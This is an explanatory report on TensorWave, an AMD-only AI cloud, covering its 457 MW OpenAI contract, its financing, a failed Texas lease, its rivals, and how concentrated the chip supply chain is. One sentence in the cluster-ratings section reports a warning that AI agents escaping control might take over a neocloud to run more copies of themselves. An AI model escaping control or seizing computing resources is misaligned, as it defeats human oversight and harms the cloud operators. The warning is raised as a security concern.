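# TensorWave, the market for rented AI chips, and governance through the chip supply

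## What TensorWave is and what it has agreed to build

TensorWave is a cloud company in Las Vegas, started in 2023, that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence. Unlike nearly all its competitors, it uses only AMD accelerators, in a market that runs mostly on Nvidia chips. Accelerators are chips that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models; the best known are the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) of Nvidia and AMD and the TPUs of Google. On 16 November 2026, TensorWave announced that it would supply OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, with 457 megawatts (MW) of capacity, around thirteen times what TensorWave reportedly runs today.

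Most buyers of AI computing power depend on a single chip designer, Nvidia, which weakens their bargaining position. This dependence also means that governments would have only a few firms to deal with if they wanted rules on who may train the most powerful models. A large cloud without Nvidia chips could affect both, if TensorWave manages to build it.

### What a neocloud sells

A neocloud is a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Amazon and Microsoft also rent them out, but alongside storage, databases and many other services. Some neocloud customers rent a few chips by the hour. Others reserve a whole site for years, and the neocloud finds a building with enough electricity, fills it with chips and keeps them running. According to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026), a customer with its own site can choose its racks,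 networking and cooling, but it also depends on the supplier's construction schedule.

Companies state contracts of this size in megawatts because electricity is often harder to get than floor space, and because a power connection outlasts the chips it feeds. The usual figure is IT capacity, the power available to computing equipment. The whole site draws more because of cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. Fierce Network's *Schneider Electric, AMD unveil Helios AI blueprint* (2026) puts the industry average near 1.5 and the best case for a new AMD-based design at 1.12. At those ratios, 457 MW of IT capacity would need between about 512 and 686 MW from the grid or on-site generators. Megawatts don't measure how much computing the customer gets, which depends on the chip.

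TensorWave is a cloud operator, one of several kinds of company involved in supplying rented AI accelerators. AMD designs the accelerators that TensorWave rents out. A foundry makes the processor, and the main foundry for accelerators is TSMC in Taiwan. Other manufacturers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, joins the processor and memory dies into one accelerator, and equipment makers assemble accelerators into servers and racks. A data-centre owner provides the building and the power, the cloud operator runs the machines, and a user such as OpenAI rents them. TensorWave usually rents its data-centre space, and so far it has had more trouble with its landlords than with its chips.

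### AMD as supplier and shareholder

Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* that TensorWave was the first public cloud to deploy AMD's MI300X. TensorWave later added the newer MI325X and MI355X. Its largest known installation is a training cluster of 8,192 MI325X chips, which TensorWave (2026) called one of the largest AMD-based training clusters in North America in its June 2026 funding announcement. The announcement also named as customers Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, and Luma AI, which makes video-generation models.

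AMD was an early investor in TensorWave. Its investment arm, AMD Ventures, took part in a $43 million round led by Nexus VP. In May 2025 TensorWave announced another $100 million, in a round led by AMD Ventures and the hedge fund Magnetar, and forecast an annual revenue run rate of more than $100 million by the end of that year, 20 times the rate a year earlier. The same two investors led the round of 10 June 2026, which raised $350 million at a valuation of $1.55 billion. The Next Web's *TensorWave raises $350M led by AMD to build an Nvidia-free AI cloud* puts the valuation a year earlier at roughly $400 million.

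This is supplier financing, in which a chip designer invests in, provides guarantees for, or awards equity to a company that buys or rents its chips. Some of what AMD invests can come back to it as chip sales. TensorWave did not say how much each investor contributed to either of its two large rounds, so the size of AMD's stake is unknown. But AMD's part in both rounds makes TensorWave's growth weaker evidence of demand for AMD chips, because some of that growth reflects AMD's wish to have such a customer. The arrangement still makes commercial sense. Few investors have a better reason to back a young cloud company that does not use the dominant designer's chips than that designer's rival, and The Next Web counts cheaper access to chips among the benefits for TensorWave.

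### The OpenAI agreement

The contract with OpenAI runs for six years and covers several sites in the United States. TensorWave will install AMD's MI455X accelerators in Helios racks, link the racks by Ethernet and reserve the sites for OpenAI. According to Dina, the first capacity should come online in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028, and the deal falls under the partnership in which OpenAI and AMD plan to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD hardware. TensorWave and OpenAI have not disclosed the price, the sites or the number of chips.

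The number of chips is open to estimate, because the design of the rack is public. Helios puts 72 MI455X chips in one rack and connects them so closely that software can treat them as a single machine. AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* describes it as a reference design for equipment makers to build from, which AMD does not itself sell as a finished product. Each chip carries 432 gigabytes of HBM. AMD's own specifications give no figure for the rack's power, but Schneider Electric, which makes power and cooling equipment, has published a data-centre design with AMD that allows up to 246 kilowatts (kW) per rack. The estimate is then:

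457,000 kW ÷ 246 kW per rack ≈ 1,858 racks

1,858 racks × 72 chips per rack ≈ 134,000 chips

That would be about sixteen times the number of chips in TensorWave's MI325X cluster, and each chip would be two generations newer. The 457 MW could plausibly power anywhere from about 120,000 to 165,000 chips. The high figure assumes that the racks draw 200 kW in practice rather than their design maximum of 246 kW. The low figure assumes that they draw the maximum and that a tenth of the IT capacity goes to storage and network switches outside the racks.

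*AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported a price of $5 million to $5.5 million per rack. At that price, 1,858 racks would cost between $9.3 billion and $10.2 billion, excluding buildings and electricity, though large buyers may well pay less. TensorWave's three known funding rounds total $493 million, about a twentieth of that. The rest would have to come from loans, new shares, leased hardware, advance payments from OpenAI or further help from AMD. A six-year contract with OpenAI is useful security for a lender, which is one reason a company of TensorWave's size can sign for this much. But lenders also want to know that the sites will open on time.

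### Thirty-five megawatts and two gigawatts

Nexithon Technologies puts TensorWave's current installed capacity at 35 MW. The figure deserves some caution, because Nexithon gives no source and TensorWave gives chip counts rather than megawatts in its funding announcements, but it is at least the right order of magnitude. TensorWave's 8,192 MI325X chips would need 28 MW if each drew 3.4 kW, the per-chip draw of a full Helios rack. These older chips draw less than that, and TensorWave's MI300X and MI355X machines would have to account for the rest of the 35 MW.

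From there TensorWave has to reach more than 450 MW in about fourteen months. Nexithon reports that the company employs 225 people and plans to employ more than 1,000 by the end of 2027.

The opening date depends partly on when AMD ships Helios. AMD's page on Helios gives the second half of 2026 for volume deployments, while Fierce Network, reporting from AMD's July event, expected volume shipments only in 2027. ABI Research (2026) put engineering samples in the second half of 2026 and mass production from the second quarter of 2027. TensorWave has promised OpenAI the first capacity in the first half of 2027, which on ABI's dates leaves at most three months after mass production starts. A small first delivery could still meet that promise, since the companies have not said how many megawatts the first phase contains.

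In June TensorWave announced that it had "secured more than 2 gigawatts of long-term data center capacity", and repeated the figure in November. That is 2,000 MW, more than four times the OpenAI contract and nearly sixty times the reported 35 MW. The company did not give sites, opening dates or the type of contract. In this business "secured" can mean a signed lease on a finished building, a lease on a building that nobody has started, an option to expand, or a reservation that lapses if the money does not arrive. The claim suggests that TensorWave has been negotiating for land and power on a scale that matches its ambitions, but it is not evidence that 2 gigawatts have permits, a grid connection or financing, or are already running.

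### The Fermi lease

One of TensorWave's leases became public in some detail because the landlord, Fermi, is publicly traded and had to inform its investors. Rick Perry, a former Texas governor and US energy secretary, founded the Texas company with Toby Neugebauer in 2025. Fermi wants to build an enormous campus of data centres and power plants near Amarillo, called Project Matador. Before TensorWave, it had already lost one prospective tenant, which had signed only a non-binding letter of intent.

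In August 2026 Fermi (2026) announced a binding lease with TensorWave for 222 MW, starting in the second half of 2027, with plans to grow to more than 650 MW over three phases. 金融界's *美股异动* (2026), a Chinese market report, lists an initial term of 15 years, about $6.5 billion in total revenue for Fermi, and rights for TensorWave to expand into two more data centres. It describes the 222 MW as the building's total power, but later coverage treats it as IT capacity. If 222 MW is the total, it would leave 198 MW for computers at a PUE of 1.12, and only 148 MW at the industry average.

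Spread evenly over 15 years, $6.5 billion comes to about $433 million a year. That is more than TensorWave raised in its June funding round and more than four times the $100 million annual revenue rate it had hoped to pass by the end of 2025. Lenders who finance a landlord's data centre look first at whether the tenant can pay. If that is in doubt, the usual remedy is a guaranty, in which a richer party promises to pay if the tenant does not. The tenant on this lease was a TensorWave subsidiary, TensorWave TEX1.

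The guaranty delayed the closing of the lease. A lease can bind both sides and still have conditions to meet before it closes and takes full effect. On 22 September Fermi (2026) announced that the parties had moved the closing to 31 October while they continued to discuss the guaranty. In mid-October AMD, already TensorWave's supplier and shareholder, agreed to provide credit support for the first phase to Fermi, TensorWave's landlord. ServerNews' *AMD поможет Fermi построить колоссальный ИИ-кампус Project Matador в Техасе* (2026), which follows an account in the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, explains that AMD would in effect guarantee Fermi's obligations, helping it borrow for construction, and that the two companies also set terms for growth to 650 MW.

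Fermi's shares rose by 14% on the news (Holloway, 2026, *Fermi shares jump ~14% on AMD credit support deal*). Even so, they closed on 14 October at $3.16, less than half of the $7.17 they had reached after the lease announcement in August.

The lease then seems to have fallen through. Nexithon Technologies reports that Fermi and TensorWave separated earlier in November, before the OpenAI announcement, but it gives no reason and cites no filing by Fermi. A 5 December list of unfinished AI financings, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), offers some indirect support. Its entry on Project Matador does not mention TensorWave, but it says the deal was still waiting on a non-binding letter of intent. Fermi would hardly be back to relying on such a letter if it still had a binding lease for the first phase. The separation is therefore probable, but it lacks confirmation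 from Fermi. Cape Fear Advisors also put the interest on Fermi's turbine and equipment loans at 12.3% to 16.9%, which gives an idea of how risky lenders consider the project.

If the report is right, a signed lease, a stated price and AMD's credit were not enough to get a 222 MW project to closing. The OpenAI contract may fare better, because OpenAI's name would reassure a lender far more than TensorWave's alone. Nobody has said that Matador was meant for OpenAI, and it could not have supplied the first delivery because its power was due only in the second half of 2027. But 222 MW is nearly half of the 457 MW in the OpenAI contract, and TensorWave has not announced where that capacity will go. The only other site agreement that Nexithon identifies, with the data-centre company TecFusions for locations in Pennsylvania and Arizona, is for 20 MW.

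## How TensorWave compares with CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius

TensorWave's rivals also struggle to open sites on time and to pay for them, but they are far larger. CoreWeave had over 1.7 gigawatts (GW) running at the end of September 2026, nearly fifty times TensorWave's reported 35 MW. It switched on about 200 MW in the third quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). To finish the OpenAI sites by early 2028, TensorWave would have to add nearly 100 MW a quarter, about half CoreWeave's pace. Even CoreWeave signs contracts for power much faster than it can use it. It contracted for more than 900 MW in the third quarter, and about 2.9 GW of the 4.6 GW it has under contract is not yet running.

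Nebius, based in Amsterdam, ranks next by contracted power among the companies that report it, with 4 GW, according to ServerNews' coverage of its third-quarter results, *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). Lambda, a Californian company, plans to go public in 2027. Its backlog, the contracted revenue for services it has yet to deliver, rose from $15 billion in June to $50 billion in September, according to 金融界's *出租算力的Lambda积压订单增至500亿美元，投前估值145亿美元* (2026). Crusoe started in 2018 by burning waste gas from oil fields to mine cryptocurrency and now builds AI campuses. Its September funding round valued it at $30.9 billion, according to Dina's *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation* (2026). That is about twenty times TensorWave's valuation in June.

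CoreWeave and Nebius are publicly traded and publish results every quarter. The other three are private, and a dash in the table marks a figure they do not regularly disclose.

| | CoreWeave | Nebius | Lambda | Crusoe | TensorWave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of figures | Q3 2026 | Q3 2026, unless dated | August–October 2026 | September 2026 | June–November 2026, unless dated |
| Running power | Over 1.7 GW | Goal of 0.8–1 GW by end of 2026 (set November 2025) | – | – | About 35 MW (reported) |
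| Contracted power | Over 4.6 GW | 4 GW | – | – | Over 2 GW "secured", terms undisclosed |
| Revenue | $3.66bn in the quarter | $981m in the quarter | Over $1.5bn expected in 2026 | – | Forecast of over $100m a year by end of 2025 |
| Backlog | $132.5bn | About $38.7bn | $50bn | –; one contract of about $13bn | –; OpenAI price undisclosed |
| Debt and other funding | $46.9bn of debt | $10bn of customer prepayments expected in 2026 | $917m loan secured on chips; total debt – | $3.9bn share sale; debt – | $493m from three known rounds; debt – |
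| Main customers | Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Jane Street | OpenAI |
| Accelerators | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia and some AMD | AMD only |
| Supplier's stake | Nvidia, including $2bn of shares bought in January 2026 | Nvidia, including $2bn agreed in March 2026 | Nvidia, size undisclosed | Nvidia, size undisclosed | AMD, size undisclosed |

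The Nebius power goal comes from Converge Digest (2025). Nebius has since moved some of the capacity it rents from other data-centre owners to the first half of 2027. Lambda's revenue forecast comes from 金融界's *AI算力资本战再升级!英伟达系“新云”Lambda拟融资30亿美元 为算力版图与IPO装填“弹药* (2026), and Crusoe's customer list comes from HedgeCo.Net's *Crusoe Raised Over $3 Billion at a Roughly $30 Billion Valuation* (2026).

Lambda is in some ways the closest match to TensorWave. Its backlog is more than thirty times its expected revenue for the year, against about ten times at CoreWeave, so it too has sold far more than it has built. One customer, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also accounts for $35 billion of Lambda's $50 billion backlog. Nebius depends on few customers as well. In June, S&P Global (2026) counted more than $45 billion of long-term agreements at Nebius, including a deal with Meta worth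 up to $27 billion.

"Nvidia-based" is a fair description of CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, but Crusoe announced in June 2025 that it would buy about $400 million of AMD chips. A customer who wants AMD chips can therefore rent them from a company other than TensorWave.

### Paying for chips before the rent arrives

A neocloud has to buy chips and fit out a building before its customer starts using them, and the customer then pays over several years. In the third quarter CoreWeave spent $9.4 billion on equipment and had revenue of $3.66 billion. Neoclouds fill the gap with loans, share sales, advance payments from customers and money from their chip suppliers.

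Loans are CoreWeave's largest source of funding. Under a delayed-draw term loan, the lender commits a sum and the company draws on it as equipment arrives, with the chips as security. Chips are awkward security because their resale value is hard to forecast, as Dina noted in *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO* (2026), writing about the $917 million Lambda had borrowed this way. Lenders protect themselves by advancing only part of the price and asking for quick repayment. Cape Fear Advisors reported that a loan CoreWeave took out in August 2026 covers 70% of the cost of the GPUs and runs for about four and a half years after repayments begin. CoreWeave depreciates the same kind of equipment over six years, so it must repay the lender well before it expects the chips to wear out.

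A contract with a rich customer gives the lender better security than used chips, because the customer still needs the machines and still owes rent for them if the neocloud gets into trouble. CoreWeave, for example, pays an effective 7% on an $8.5 billion loan secured on the equipment that serves Meta, even though the lender has almost no claim on the rest of CoreWeave. It pays 9 to 11% on most of the loans that it guarantees itself, and 15% on the oldest of them, from July 2023. Part of the difference reflects when CoreWeave borrowed, but a saving of two to four percentage points on $8.5 billion comes to between $170 million and $340 million in the first year.

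Investors have grown warier of CoreWeave's debts this autumn, which makes such contracts more valuable. Yields on some of its bonds recently passed 16% (Wheatley, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, 2026). CoreWeave is planning another loan tied to customer contracts, and early talks suggested a rate of 7 to 7.5% (Dina, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, 2026). The company already paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter, more than twice its adjusted operating income.

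Financing on the same terms would be hard for TensorWave. The racks for the OpenAI contract would cost roughly $9.3 billion to $10.2 billion at the reported price. If a lender covered 70% of that, TensorWave would still need $2.8 billion to $3.1 billion from other sources, about six times its known funding. Lenders should like the contract's six-year term, which would outlast a four-and-a-half-year loan. It is less certain that OpenAI's promise would earn a rate close to Meta's, because Meta pays for its own data centres out of operating cash, while OpenAI has relied heavily on investors.

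CoreWeave's latest revenue works out at roughly $9 million a year for each running megawatt. At that rate, the contract's 457 MW would bring in about $4 billion a year, enough to cover the racks in two and a half years if TensorWave didn't also have to pay for rent, electricity, staff and interest. OpenAI may have negotiated a lower price for so large an order. Nebius has been getting over $25 million a year per megawatt on the contracts it signed in the third quarter, but it signed them during a severe shortage.

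That shortage has also made customers willing to pay in advance. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in the third quarter for services it had not yet delivered and expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. At Nebius, prepayments on qualifying contracts from the third quarter covered more than the capital cost of serving them, compared with 50 to 60% in the second quarter. Prepayments are a cheap source of funding, but the neocloud has to deliver working machines on time to earn them. TensorWave has not said whether OpenAI will pay anything in advance, but if OpenAI does, the missing $3 billion will be a much smaller problem.

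### Nvidia's backing and AMD's

Nvidia finances its customers on a large scale. According to Dina, its commitments to buy shares in other companies passed $40 billion in 2026, and almost every company that receives the money spends a large part of it on Nvidia hardware. All four of TensorWave's rivals have received some of this support.

CoreWeave has had the most varied support from its chip supplier. Besides buying its shares, Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to pay for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to other customers, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion that runs until April 2032. This works much like a guarantee for lenders, who know that Nvidia will pay for data centre space that would otherwise stand empty. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts in November that customers' prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia would supply most of the capital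 the company needs in 2027, as Wheatley reported.

The other three have received less from Nvidia, at least in public. Nvidia bought into Nebius in a share sale in December 2024 and agreed to invest $2 billion more in March 2026. Its venture arm is a Lambda shareholder, and The Information reported in September 2025 that Nvidia would also rent back about $1.5 billion of capacity on its own chips from Lambda. Nvidia joined Crusoe's $1.38 billion funding round in October 2025. It has also offered guarantees beyond these four companies. Cape Fear Advisors describes a $3.1 billion loan to ZanKore, an Indonesian project, that depends on a contract under which Nvidia would take unsold capacity. The two sides had not finished the terms by early December.

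AMD supports TensorWave in the same ways. It holds shares in the company, sells it chips and offered credit support for the Fermi site. That credit support would have backed the landlord's borrowing, while Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave covers unsold capacity. Either kind of promise puts the chip designer's money behind a data centre that lenders might otherwise avoid. The Information reported in February 2026 that AMD also backed a $300 million loan for Crusoe to buy AMD chips.

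TensorWave's tie to AMD is therefore similar to its rivals' ties to Nvidia, but it matters more to TensorWave than theirs do to them. Nvidia's $2 billion purchase of CoreWeave shares in January equals about 4% of CoreWeave's debt, while AMD has joined every known TensorWave funding round. If Nvidia stopped investing, CoreWeave could still borrow against its contract with Meta, though it would still need Nvidia's chips. If AMD withdrew, TensorWave could lose its supplier, a leading shareholder and its most likely guarantor at the same time.

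As Dina points out, supplier financing does little harm if the final customers are real, and investors disagree about how much of the demand is real. OpenAI's contract counts in TensorWave's favour, because TensorWave would be renting to a company with an obvious use for the machines. But OpenAI has its own financial arrangement with AMD, so even this order is not quite independent of the supplier.

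### What the renter gets from the chips

OpenAI will use AMD's MI455X at TensorWave, while CoreWeave is now installing Nvidia's Rubin. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) compares the two chips for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centres. The MI455X has 432 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, 50% more than Rubin's 288, and can read from it at 23.3 terabytes a second, against Rubin's 22. Its peak speed in FP8, an 8-bit number format common in AI work, is 20 quadrillion operations a second, against Rubin's 17.5.

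AMD's extra memory lets a customer fit a larger model on fewer chips, or serve more users from one copy of it. Memory bandwidth, where AMD is only about 6% ahead, often limits how quickly a chip can generate text, because the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters. The 14% lead in peak arithmetic matters most in training and in processing long prompts. These figures are the designers' own specifications, and real programs reach only part of the peak. Shan and colleagues considered AMD's lead modest given how much more silicon the MI455X contains, and attributed the small gap to Nvidia's better internal chip design.

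Nvidia's new systems are also arriving earlier than AMD's. CoreWeave brought its first multi-rack Rubin systems online in the third quarter of 2026, while TensorWave has promised its first MI455X capacity for the first half of 2027. The delay comes largely from AMD's rack, Helios. In July Shan and colleagues reported a slow start to production and reliability problems in the backplane, the part that carries signals between the chips and the switches. The signals weaken so much that each rack needs over 550 extra components to restore them. The rack also uses many internal cables, each of which can fail during assembly. Nvidia had trouble with such cables in an earlier generation and has since removed them.

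A renter also depends on the software. CUDA is Nvidia's set of programming tools, and developers have written AI programs for it for almost two decades. ROCm is AMD's equivalent, much of it open source. A customer who switches may not need to rewrite everything, because popular programs for running models, such as vLLM and SGLang, support both. But for years these programs were less reliable on AMD chips. SemiAnalysis once said AMD had no chance of catching up. Microsoft tried the MI300X in 2023, then skipped the next two generations because of faulty memory and poor software.

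SemiAnalysis now rates AMD's chances as great if it solves its rack problems and gives its own programmers enough chips to test on. It bases this partly on InferenceX, its ongoing benchmark of how fast different chips serve AI models. On MiniMax M3, a recent model, AMD's MI355X caught up with Nvidia's B200. AMD was also competitive from the day the model was released in a more difficult setup that spreads the work over several machines. With DeepSeek R1, an earlier model, AMD had struggled for many months to reach parity in such setups. AMD itself reports that its optimised code speeds up inference on a single machine by 8 to 20% over the standard configuration on the same hardware, a narrower comparison that is less useful to a renter.

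These results may not hold for the MI455X. It uses a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD's programmers have to rewrite and retest much of the low-level code. Rubin's instruction set is very similar to its predecessor's. AMD had planned to have nightly public tests of vLLM and SGLang running on the MI455X by July 2026, but it missed that date and moved it to October. This is less of a problem for OpenAI, which can afford to write its own code, than for a company with a few programmers. AI models also speed up the work. Tom Brown, who runs computing at Anthropic, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal model-serving system running on AMD hardware.

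Comparing prices is harder, because large customers negotiate in private. CoreWeave's management told analysts that its prices rose by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, or about 38% in total. They also said its older Ampere and Hopper chips cost 30 to 50% more to rent than in the second quarter. These figures don't come from a published price list, but they suggest that a second source of chips is now worth having even if it requires extra software work. A cloud with free capacity can charge high prices for chips that few customers wanted two years ago.

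### How well the clouds run

Fast chips are of little use if the cluster keeps breaking down. SemiAnalysis rates neoclouds on this in ClusterMAX, and it published its latest ratings in September in *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). It reviewed 77 of the 323 providers it tracks and has interviewed well over 200 people who use such clouds. Its criteria fall into ten categories, and the areas it tests include computing, networking, storage, job scheduling, monitoring and support. CoreWeave and Nebius received Platinum, the highest rating. Lambda and TensorWave kept their Silver, and Crusoe dropped to Bronze. Only 19 providers earned a medal, so Silver is a respectable result for a company of TensorWave's size.

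The ratings cover managed clusters, which the cloud company sets up and maintains for the customer. They do not measure how well a company builds data centres or secures electricity. This probably matters for Crusoe, whose main strength is building large campuses, and it makes the Silver rating less useful to OpenAI. A customer that reserves whole sites and has its own engineers needs TensorWave to finish the buildings and keep the hardware running more than it needs a convenient login page.

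SemiAnalysis also tested security and published some of its findings a few weeks before the ratings. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity. He warned that AI agents that escape control may try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves, and urged companies with strong cyber models to help protect neoclouds.

The most detailed outside account of TensorWave's service comes from the previous edition of ClusterMAX, in November 2025. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Tensorwave*, counted seven interruptions in two months, some lasting hours or days. The causes included hardware and firmware faults in the servers, maintenance on storage and network equipment, and a power cut, but none came directly from the AMD chips. The reviewers attributed the company's setup problems to inexperience with shared clusters of this size. TensorWave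 responded quickly to their complaints, and reliability improved over time.

The use of AMD chips played some part in these difficulties. Clouds that use Nvidia chips can build their monitoring on a tool that Nvidia provides, but Nanos and colleagues found that TensorWave had to build much of its own from scratch. Its dashboard lacked important information about the health of the chips, and the system did not automatically take faulty machines out of service. A cloud that runs only AMD hardware has fewer competitors to learn from in solving such problems.

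TensorWave gives SemiAnalysis free access to AMD chips for benchmarking that goes well beyond these ratings, and the reviewers thank it in the review. This is a reason for some caution about the Silver rating, although the review also calls the platform "largely unstable", which makes favouritism seem unlikely. The 2025 review also describes a far smaller cluster than the OpenAI sites would need, and those sites would use a type of liquid-cooled rack that TensorWave has not yet run for customers.

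## Does a second chip designer make frontier compute less concentrated?

A large AMD cloud gives buyers an alternative to Nvidia, but mostly the same companies manufacture both firms' chips. TensorWave's new sites will serve OpenAI, which is already among the largest users of frontier compute (the computing power used to train and run the most capable AI models). AMD's growth therefore makes chip design less concentrated, but it does little to diversify manufacturing and may leave frontier compute with fewer companies.

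### The concentration index

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A market with only one firm scores 100² = 10,000, and one with many tiny firms scores near zero. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Suppose three chip designers hold 70%, 20% and 10% of a market:

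70² + 20² + 10² = 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400

If the smallest then takes ten percentage points from the largest, the index falls by 1,000:

60² + 20² + 20² = 3,600 + 400 + 400 = 4,400

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. That number rises from about 1.9 to 2.3. But if all three designers order from a single foundry, the index for the foundry layer stays at 10,000. Buyers still depend on that one company because it makes every chip, however many designers compete for their orders.

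The best public figures for the real market come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power. Chip designers rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. For most of the ranges in its *AI Chip Sales*, the high end is about twice the low end. The shares below are Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, and the index values are calculated from them using the formula above.

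| Layer | Main firms | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|
| Designers, by advanced packaging used | Nvidia 58.5%, Google 13%, AMD 8.6%, Amazon about 7% | 3,700–3,900 |
| Designers, by high-bandwidth memory bought | Nvidia 69%, Google 8%, AMD 7%, Amazon 6% | 5,000 |
| Foundries, for the most advanced chips | TSMC about 90% | 8,100–8,200 |
| CoWoS advanced packaging | TSMC | 10,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory makers | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | At least 3,300 |
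| Owners of the chips, including clouds | Google about 25%; Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle 46% together | 1,200 |
| Five leading AI laboratories, by computing power used | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | 2,300 |

The value for memory makers is a minimum, because three firms of equal size would give 3,333 and any difference in size raises it. TSMC's share depends on how broadly one defines the market. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, forecasts that TSMC will have 44% of a much broader market this year. TSMC makes the processors for the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so the foundry index for those accelerators is effectively 10,000.

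### Designers, owners and users

Nvidia's lead over other designers grew in 2025. Its share of the world's HBM rose from 45.6% to 69.3%, according to Epoch AI, partly because its newer chips carry more memory and partly because US export controls cut off most Chinese buyers. That share alone contributed about 2,080 points to the index in 2024 and about 4,800 in 2025.

AMD could reverse some of this. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* reports an estimate that AMD's share of packaging demand will rise from about 9% in 2026 to 20% in 2027. If AMD took all of that gain from Nvidia, the packaging-based index for designers would fall from about 3,700 to 2,800. The effect on accelerators would be smaller, because the estimate includes AMD's server processors.

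Nvidia also had serious rivals before AMD grew, so a laboratory that wanted to depend less on Nvidia could already do so. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 Google's own TPUs had almost as much computing power as 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick. That is about a fifth of all the AI computing power that chip designers had sold. Amazon's Trainium chips are another alternative. Anthropic uses Trainium chips equivalent to around 500,000 H100s at a single Amazon campus in Indiana, and it also rents TPUs from Google.

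AMD adds a chip that any cloud company can buy. Until 2026, Google was the only direct buyer of its TPUs, so a laboratory that wanted them had to rent them from Google, which trains competing models. TensorWave, Microsoft and Oracle can all buy the same AMD chip and compete to rent it out.

Ownership of AI chips is much less concentrated than their design, but it is becoming more concentrated while design becomes less so. The five largest owners held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A new cloud company slightly counters that trend. TensorWave's OpenAI sites would have roughly 134,000 chips, each with about ten times an H100's peak speed, for a total equal to some 1.3 million H100s. The world total was equal to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, after roughly tripling that year. If it keeps tripling each year,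 the sites will make up less than 1% of the total when TensorWave finishes them.

The same addition is large for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15% of the world's working supply. Anthropic probably had a little over 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The figures for Google DeepMind (just under 2 million) and Meta's frontier laboratory (about 1 million) are guesses, because their parent companies also use AI chips for advertising and other work. Together, the five had less than half of the world's AI computing power, and many other users had the rest. But OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year while the world's was tripling, and Anthropic's was probably growing even faster.

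### Who makes AMD's newest chip

TSMC makes the dies for the MI455X. Eight compute dies, built on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, the newest in production, sit on top of two larger dies that hold fast memory and connections. Two more dies handle communication with the rest of the rack. TSMC then uses a version of CoWoS to join all of these to twelve stacks of HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory. Shan and colleagues describe the result as the largest package of its type now shipping.

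Nvidia's Rubin also needs processors and packaging from TSMC, as well as HBM4. In 2026 AMD and Nvidia are the only companies shipping accelerators with HBM4, so they compete directly for it. They compete less for processors, because Rubin's compute dies use TSMC's older 3-nanometre process.

The biggest difference is in the rack, where AMD's Helios connects its 72 chips through twelve Tomahawk 6 switches from Broadcom, while Nvidia designs its own. AMD had no real choice of supplier, since Broadcom is the only company that sells switches of that speed to others. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom also handles the physical design of Google's TPUs and orders them from TSMC. Two of Nvidia's main rivals therefore rely on the same company, and a customer who moves from Nvidia to AMD takes on a dependence on Broadcom that Nvidia's own racks avoid.

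### Extra chips or a different division

Whether AMD's orders increase the world's supply of accelerators depends on which component is scarce. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging. TSMC then expanded quickly, and by the end of 2025 the four big American designers were using about 84% of its CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC forecasts that this capacity will grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce.

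At that pace AMD can grow without taking packaging away from anyone. Digital Citizen reports an estimate that AMD will use 130,000 wafers in 2026 and 530,000 in 2027. If those are 9% and 20% of total demand, the totals are about 1.4 million wafers in 2026 and 2.7 million in 2027. AMD would take a third of the increase, and all other buyers combined would still have about 60% more wafers than in 2026.

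Memory supply is harder to expand. The four designers used 97% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2025, and all three makers have effectively sold out. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027 and notes that customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Until new lines open, most of the memory that goes into AMD's chips is unavailable to other designers.

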